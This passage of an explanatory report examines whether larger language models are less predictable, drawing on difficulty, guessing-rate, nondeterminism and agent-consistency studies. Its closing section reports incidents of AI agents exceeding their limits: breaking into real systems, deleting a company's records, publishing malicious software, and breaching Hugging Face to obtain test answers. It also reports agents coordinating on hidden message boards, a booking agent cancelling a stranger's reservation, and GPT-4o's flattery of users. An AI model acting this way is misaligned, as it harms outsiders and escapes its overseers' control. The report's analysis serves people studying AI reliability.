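where "again" refers to a second wording of the same question, picked at random. If a model gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording, $s$ is 1. If it gets every question right in half of its wordings, $s$ is 0.5, the lowest possible value. The researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 100.

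### Human difficulty as a guide to errors

People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. Every model got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high for every task and model family except BLOOM on addition. People are therefore sensible to trust a model less on questions that look hard.

The models made errors at almost every level of difficulty, including the easiest. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 came close to perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but overall it improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. In these three model families, the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models did not shrink over time. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's press release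 for the study, notes that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had suggested in 2022 that it might.

A model can improve on every kind of question while its errors become harder to predict. Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard. An older model gets 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and a newer model gets 65% and 40%. Someone who predicts whether each of the older model's answers will be right, knowing only its average success rate, has an expected squared error of 0.228. Knowing whether each question is easy or hard reduces that to 0.165, a drop of 27%. For the newer model, the same information reduces the error by only 6%, from 0.249 to 0.234, so difficulty is little help in predicting which answers it will get wrong.

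How much users lose by this is debatable. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues point out that early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people began to rely on them, but then one would fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The early models' failures were easier to predict, but those models were of little use for arithmetic.

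### Fewer non-answers and more wrong ones

For the models with known training compute, the researchers plotted each outcome against FLOP. Correct answers increased with compute, as expected. Wrong answers did not decrease, and among raw models they increased considerably. Since the three outcomes have to add up to 100%, the growth came at the expense of avoidant replies. The researchers also calculated what share of a model's failures were wrong answers:

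$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{avoidant}}$$

This share rose steeply with compute. They call the tendency "ultracrepidarian", an old word for people who give opinions on subjects they know nothing about.

This is the study's strongest evidence that more compute makes errors harder to find, since a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise than a non-answer. But much of the raw models' avoidance was rambling that nobody could read as an answer, rather than caution. Among the tuned models, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of statements that the model did not know. The researchers consider this a positive trend, though it was too small and inconsistent to make up for the overall drop in avoidance.

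In most cases, the models also avoided answering hard questions about as often as easy ones, even though they made more errors on the hard ones. Ideally, they would avoid answering more often as questions got harder.

### Separating size from tuning

The sharpest contrasts in the study are between small raw models and large tuned ones, which differ in both size and tuning. Nine pairs of models help to separate the two effects, because the raw and tuned versions in each pair share the same pre-training. BigScience released both versions of BLOOM at six sizes, and Meta released both versions of LLaMA 2 at three.

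| | With more training compute | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | More | More |
| Wrong answers | More in raw models, no fewer in tuned ones | More |
| Avoidant replies | Fewer | Far fewer |
| Stability across wordings | Highest in the largest tuned models | Higher |
| Match between errors and human difficulty | No clear improvement | Lower |

Tuning accounts for much of the loss of reliability that the paper's title attributes to "larger and more instructable" models. It produced the clearest drop in difficulty concordance and the sharpest fall in avoidance. The effect of compute on wrong answers was strongest in raw models, which the woman asking about her benefits would not be using. In tuned models, extra compute had a more modest effect, increasing the number of correct answers without reducing the number of wrong ones.

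Tuned models depended less on how a question was worded, and the largest of them were the most stable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models behaved less predictably. The gain in stability was large in the GPT family and smaller in LLaMA. Some inconsistency remained at every level of difficulty, and certain wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones.

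Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues don't think any of this is inevitable. Developers wanted models that looked helpful and scored well on benchmarks, which give the same credit for a correct answer whether the question is easy or hard. Tuning had usually penalised hedging. The researchers suggest training models on data about what people find difficult, and teaching them when to decline to answer.

### Whether people notice a wrong answer

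In a second survey, participants saw questions with a model's answers and judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or avoidant, with the option to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, accepting a wrong answer as correct, was rare enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. People often accepted wrong answers even to questions they could recognise as hard.

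Most of the participants were not experts, as the researchers acknowledge. A caseworker who knows the food-assistance rules would presumably catch more errors than they did, but the woman on the county website would be in much the same position as the participants. The paper reports these mistakes by question difficulty and doesn't compare models of different sizes, so the survey doesn't show whether larger models' errors are harder to spot. It is still good evidence that people are poor at checking answers, which matters for any rule that relies on them to do it.

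### Reactions and later models

The study was out of date in one important respect when it appeared, because OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two weeks earlier. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions from outside experts, who mostly praised the work but raised this problem. Pablo Haya Coll, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, noted that the journal had received the paper in June 2023. He expected the conclusions to hold for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used much the same approach as their predecessors. But when he tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, it did significantly better than GPT-4 had. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, objected that anagrams, long sums and distances between cities are unusually hard for language models, and that few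 people use the models for such tasks.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published dozens of informal examples from four newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

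These examples are compatible with Haya Coll's, because a new model can fix most of the failures in a published list and still have others that no one has found yet. But the claim is about how often failures occur, which neither set of examples measures.

In larger tests of reasoning models, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known logic and maths puzzles so that the answer became trivial, much as a river-crossing puzzle does if the boat can carry everyone at once. The best models of mid-2025 did extremely well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. Someone who judged by how hard the puzzles are for humans would therefore have predicted the opposite result. But the failures followed a pattern, and anyone who knew about it could be wary of questions that closely resemble a famous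 one.

Word puzzles produce a similar mismatch. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83% of people found the word "loll", which the models missed 98% of the time. The models also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time. Words that were hard for people were generally hard for models too, but the strength of this relationship varied. Larger models in the Qwen family did better on difficult words, but their misses still rose steeply with difficulty. The leading commercial models found more words overall, and their misses rose less steeply. This resembles the invented example above, in which users have fewer clues to the better model's errors.

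By contrast, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found substantial agreement between people and models on which puzzles were hard. It used 160 puzzles that require finding the most likely explanation for some facts. People were right 82.5% of the time on puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but 47.8% of the time, which is below chance, on those it failed. Across all the models tested, the share of models that solved a puzzle had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of people who did. Many of the problems that are hard for people are therefore still hard for reasoning models, at least when the task is more like ordinary reasoning than spelling.

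### Predicting success question by question

A single measure of human difficulty is crude, and some of the same researchers have since developed a better tool. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes their 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or coping with an unusual format. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, mostly from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed well with those of five human judges on a sample.

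For each of 15 language models, a standard statistical method used past results to identify which combinations of demands tend to go with failure. It could then estimate the probability that the model would answer a new question correctly. This step used no human judgment of difficulty and did not require running the model on the new question.

The score for the predictions, AUROC, is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A very high success or failure rate doesn't by itself produce a high score, because each comparison includes one success and one failure.

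The average was 0.84 on the kinds of questions the predictor was trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar kinds of questions and 4 points on new benchmarks. A model's average accuracy, which is the information most buyers have, scores 0.5 on this test because it assigns the same probability to every question.

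Contrary to the claim that larger models are less predictable, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 0.88, and small models were less predictable. GPT-4o's own ratings could have favoured it, but it also came first with two other predictors that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. Predictability did not simply rise with ability, however, as OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model but was harder to predict than GPT-4o.

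The 2024 and 2026 results can both be right, because how predictable a model is depends on who is predicting. The 2024 study tested how well people could predict errors from how hard a question looks, while the 2026 study tested how well a program could predict them from 18 ratings and thousands of past results. As models improve, their errors may stop matching people's sense of which questions are hard but still follow patterns that a well-equipped tester can find.

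The six-person firm with the benefits chatbot could rate its own questions on the public scales, but it would also need many graded answers from the model it uses. If it relied on a predictor built from other benchmarks, the 0.75 figure would apply, and the predictor would get a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The method also uses few very hard questions and does not cover long tasks in which a model acts by itself.

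### How often current models guess

A model that declined whenever it was about to be wrong would solve the problem of locating errors by itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how close they come. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The models have no search tools, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The company reports a "hallucination rate", which is easier to understand as a guessing rate:

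$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Apart from the partly correct answers, this is the same ratio that rose with compute in the *Nature* study. If more compute still raised it, the strongest models of late 2026 should all guess often.

The rate is high for some models and low for others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon had the highest score on the company's overall index of ability when it published those figures in October.

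A high guessing rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers, because the rate leaves out every question that the model gets right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, puts the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, the highest of any model. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures, one can work out roughly what happens to every 100 questions:

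| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Guessing rate | Correct, out of all correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 87% |

Fable 5.2 guesses about as readily as Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. Its remaining errors are harder to avoid than Carbon's, since it rarely signals that it is out of its depth. A county office with staff to take over unanswered questions would do better with one of the Gemini models. Someone with nowhere else to turn might prefer the 79 correct answers and accept the risk. (A real benefits chatbot would have a database of rules to consult, so its figures would differ.)

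Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the training compute of these models, so outsiders cannot check whether it explains the spread in guessing rates, from 4% to 59%. The other evidence suggests that training choices and settings matter more than scale. Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones knew more facts but did not consistently guess less. On the current version of the test, LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, 8%.

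Models of nearly the same size can also behave very differently. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested several, including three with between 8 and 9 billion parameters, on a mixture of questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3.5-9B came closest to the ideal, declining 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered.

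The guessing rate can change quickly between OpenAI's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its guessing rate was also higher, at 59%.

The rate can even change without retraining. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at its high effort setting and 4% at medium, with the same training compute. The settings differ only in how much work the model does before answering.

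## Evidence from repeating the same task: do larger models vary more from run to run?

Changing a setting can alter how often a model guesses, but its answer to a particular question can vary even when nothing has been changed. The six-person firm could test a question on Friday and get the right answer, then receive a complaint on Monday that the model had answered the same question incorrectly.

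Two findings seem to support the claim that larger models vary more from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger models' errors are sometimes more "incoherent", and Rabanser and colleagues (2026) report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Both findings depend heavily on how the researchers measured variation.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

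Most of the variation between runs comes from sampling. In practice, the output still varies at temperature zero, even though the software makes no random choices at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds the result back to 1,230, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a tiny difference in a total can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

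Answers can vary from run to run because a server processes requests in groups, called *batches*, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the batch size, so the server may split the same sum differently each time. A claimant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though nothing those people type enters it. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

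To see how much this matters, the lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference is harmless.

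The effect is stronger in reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. Changing the number or type of chips can also change the responses. Length alone would explain part of this. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going a different way, two 100-token answers would match about 90% of the time, but two 10,000-token chains of reasoning would almost never match. (They could still reach the same conclusion.)

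Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

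Whoever runs the model has to make this choice, so a firm that buys access online depends on its provider to offer it. The mechanism does not require a large model.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, wanted to know more broadly whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They compare the second kind of failure to industrial accidents.

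To measure this, they used a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply the formula to models that they have retrained several times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and collected many answers to each question. They define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total, added up over all the questions:

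$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from variation between answers.

The simplest case is a single task that the model either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and let $p$ be the share of runs that pass. The average result is $p$, so bias² is $(1-p)^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$. Together they add up to $1-p$, the failure rate, and variance's share of that is

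$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

On a task like this, error-incoherence is just the success rate.

| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

A model whose probability of answering correctly rises from 0.2 to 0.8 makes a quarter as many errors and varies as much as before, but its error-incoherence quadruples. From 0.5 to 0.95, variance falls by about four-fifths while error-incoherence nearly doubles. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without any increase in variation, because the model's consistent errors can fall faster than its inconsistent ones.

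The paper's measure for coding tasks reduces to this when there is only one test to pass. The main metric, for multiple-choice questions, uses logarithms instead of squares, and its results don't follow the table exactly.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They used questions from MMLU, from GPQA (a set of very hard science questions) and from a collection about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. For longer tasks, they used SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software problems. They collected at least 30 answers or attempts for each question or problem.

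On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers collected 30 answers to each question by placing ten different sets of example questions before it and taking three answers with each set. Part of the variance therefore reflects sensitivity to the surrounding text, which is closer to the prompting stability that Zhou and colleagues measured than to variation between runs of an identical prompt.

The clearest pattern was that all the models showed more error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer on average. In SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a model took. One of the most variable cases was a safety question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

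Results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence, so a larger share of their errors were ones they made every time. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

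Even on those questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and lower variance. Bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. For the claim that larger models behave less predictably, the fall in variance matters more than the rise in its share. The county office cares about how often two claimants get different answers, which depends on the amount of variance.

Model size also mattered less than length of reasoning. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for the same length of time, although the larger ones were more accurate. This suggests that people may see more inconsistent failures from better models because they give them longer jobs, even if the models have become more consistent on any given job.

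The researchers also built a simplified experiment in which the effect of size was clear. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of their remaining error. However, the researchers ran these models at temperature zero and varied the starting point. The variance is therefore between different inputs, and is weak evidence of how much results vary when someone repeats the same input.

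### Objections to "incoherence"

The paper's vocabulary attracted criticism. Error-incoherence is much narrower than incoherence in the everyday sense, which means contradicting oneself or working against one's own aims. A program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, while a model that fails a single task once in a thousand attempts scores 0.999. The measure would also treat much of a good poker player's deliberate variation in play as variance.

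The paper itself blurs the distinction by including an earlier survey in which five people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also tended to seem less coherent. But coherence in the survey meant how well each one's behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, not whether a model repeats its errors.

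Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence" in their summary of the paper and describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They call its link with longer tasks their most robust finding.

Difficulty could explain that finding, because models reason for longer on harder questions and may also make more inconsistent errors on them. To hold the question constant, Hägele and colleagues compared the shorter half of the answers to each question with the longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. They found the same on SWE-bench when they compared attempts with few actions and attempts with many.

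This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. On many questions, perhaps only one or two answers have a short justification, while a long chain of reasoning can lead to any of the four. The longer half would then contain more varied answers because of how the question is built. Long reasoning might also be a sign that the model is struggling. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, the setting for how much a model should think, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the inconsistency, we would expect error-incoherence to rise.

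*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a more technical objection, which affects the comparison between sizes. When a model names a single option each time, the main metric comes out at approximately

$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_c}$$

for each question, where $p_m$ is the share of answers that go to the model's most common choice and $p_c$ is the share that are correct. If the most common choice is the correct one, the two shares are equal and the result is 1, however often the model is wrong.

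Suppose a model answers a four-option question 30 times, picking the correct option 12 times and each of the others 6 times. A second model picks the correct option 29 times out of 30. Both have an error-incoherence of 1 on this question, although the first is wrong 18 times and the second only once. As models improve, the correct option becomes their most common choice on more questions, and all the remaining error on those questions counts as variance under this metric.

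*An Investigation of Model Coherence* measured incoherence with four other metrics. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models are more incoherent than the smallest on the original metric, but on all four alternatives the largest model in every family is less incoherent than the smallest. This is fairly strong evidence that the apparent effect of size comes from the original metric, at least among models with published sizes. It does not settle whether incoherence is linked to reasoning length.

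### What averaging can fix

Variance is easier to get rid of than bias, because repeated attempts can cancel it out. If someone averages $E$ independent answers, the error becomes

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the model's stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to $1/E$, as the formula predicts, and bias stayed the same.

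For the models in the earlier table, averaging four answers reduces the error of the model with a success rate of 0.8 from 0.20 to 0.08, but reduces the error of the model with a success rate of 0.2 only from 0.80 to 0.68. The stronger model's error falls by a larger proportion because its error-incoherence is higher. Having most of a model's error come from variance is therefore an advantage for users who can run a task several times and average the answers.

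The benefits chatbot has to give one answer, so its makers would probably run the model several times and use the majority answer. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 94% of the time. If it is correct only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time, because voting favors the model's more common answer, whether it is right or wrong. When the five attempts split three to two, the firm can send the question to a caseworker without knowing which answer is correct, but it gets no such warning when the model makes the same mistake every time.

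Five attempts use about five times as much computation as one, and none of it counts as training compute. Voting also helps little when a system acts in the world, because it can't send five versions of an email and then choose the most typical. Hägele and colleagues make this point about irreversible actions.

Inconsistent errors are harder to discover before release than errors that repeat every time. If a model gets a question wrong in one of every twenty runs on average, a tester who tries it once will miss the problem 95% of the time. The tester would need to run that question 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

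### Whether AI agents have become more consistent

Repeated runs matter most for *agents*, systems that use a model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times. GAIA, the larger of their two benchmarks, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier research had found mistakes in the rest.

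Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though they are more accurate. These tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

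The two trends are not quite comparable. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. Most models already cope well with failed tools and changed data formats, so their robustness scores have little room to rise. An average that includes them will move more slowly than accuracy. The separate scores are more informative:

- Recent models are better at estimating their overall rate of success. On GAIA, they have not become better at telling which tasks they will fail.
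- Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused large drops for several on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline booking allows only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different search.
- Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.
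- Whether an agent succeeded at all often changed from run to run.

The last result affects businesses most directly. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed on all five only 33% of the time. One success may be enough for a demonstration, but a service that handles the same request every day has to succeed every time.

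Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task and so varying more between attempts. This is plausible, but the scoring formula could account for much of the result. Their consistency score for a task, $(2p-1)^2$, equals $1 - 4p(1-p)$, or one minus four times the variance in the earlier table. A model that always fails a task gets the same score as one that always succeeds, so small models can score well because they fail more often.

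The scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA fit this explanation fairly well:

| Accuracy on GAIA | Number of models | Consistency of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 30% to 60% | 7 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| Above 60% | 5 | 0.60 to 0.84 |

The least accurate model, at 12.9%, and the most accurate, at 79.2%, both score 0.84 for consistency. A model with 12.9% accuracy can't score below 0.55, however unpredictably its successes are spread, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score as low as 0. The four most accurate models score 0.83 or 0.84, as high as any in the group. If greater ability made agents more erratic, those four should have had some of the lowest scores.

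Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran those models on the default. Some of the newer models may have varied more for that reason alone. An earlier version of the study scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The figures here use the corrected formula and come from runs in which the researchers had blocked several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers.

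Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving models will not necessarily remove the problem, because only perfect accuracy guarantees consistency and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. The variance formula supports this argument, since variation is greatest on tasks that a model gets right about half the time, and a better model reaches that rate on harder tasks. A larger model can therefore be steadier than a smaller one on everything the smaller one could do, and still be erratic on the new tasks that people buy it for.

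GPT-5.5's consistency depended on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model reports an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench, where it completed 79.5% of attempts, but 0.61 on GAIA, where it completed 62.8%. Its outcome consistency score of 0.60 on GAIA means that, on at least two in five questions, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A firm that ran each of those questions once would not have seen that another attempt could have had the opposite result.

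## Evidence from real use: behaviour that providers did not anticipate

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a provider was surprised. But incident reports can't show how often a model misbehaves, or whether larger models misbehave more, partly because the newest models tend to get the most users, the longest tasks and the closest scrutiny.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, 121 of them severe, collected from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many other sessions went well. An increase in reports could come from worse models, more use or more people posting.

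Companies also differ in what they disclose. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described an Australian man who had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. When he asked it to move him up the waiting list, the assistant used a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's reservation. Axios called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government portal in June, but the public did not hear about it until September.

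Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also kept quiet about agents that left messages for each other on a German wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reply that there is no clear standard yet for reporting *misalignment*, behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post the following month, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

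The flattery surprised OpenAI because results from its standard tests and from a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which put ordinary users at risk.

The behaviour in this case came from a change OpenAI made in training an existing model, and the company removed it by restoring an earlier version. Autonomy did not cause it either, because the model was only chatting. The case is worrying for a business like the six-person firm because a model can change without any action by the firm. Tests the firm ran in March would not have revealed the behaviour that appeared in April, unless it was using a fixed version that its provider had promised not to alter.

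### Anthropic's four break-ins

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All four happened during tests that ask a model to hack into a fictional target and find hidden text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

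Two models harmed outsiders who had no part in the tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

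Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour, but its pre-release tests did not show that anything so severe was possible. It had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether the target was real and no solution within the permitted limits.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. At first it treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept referring to a simulation in their written reasoning. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and gave it clearer evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames the model's recklessness and its tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task.

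Model size explains little of this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

Autonomy mattered more, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work with no human taking a turn. Chance also affected what the models did. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into several accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. When the researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

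It is also hard to turn a count of these incidents into a rate. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, or one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so that low rate is hardly reassuring. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. In the simulated exercise, the rate for one model was 80%.

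### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI said its models had done it. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that does not settle who should be liable for such harm.

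OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether the company was surprised. In late May, an internal team had seen agents posting on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. They restarted the tests, and the agents rebuilt the message board.

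OpenAI identifies several causes:

- Many of the tasks may have been impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.
- The agents most involved had used very large amounts of reasoning, which adds to the computation a model uses after training.
- Attempts to get around technical limits had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and the training went on to reward them.
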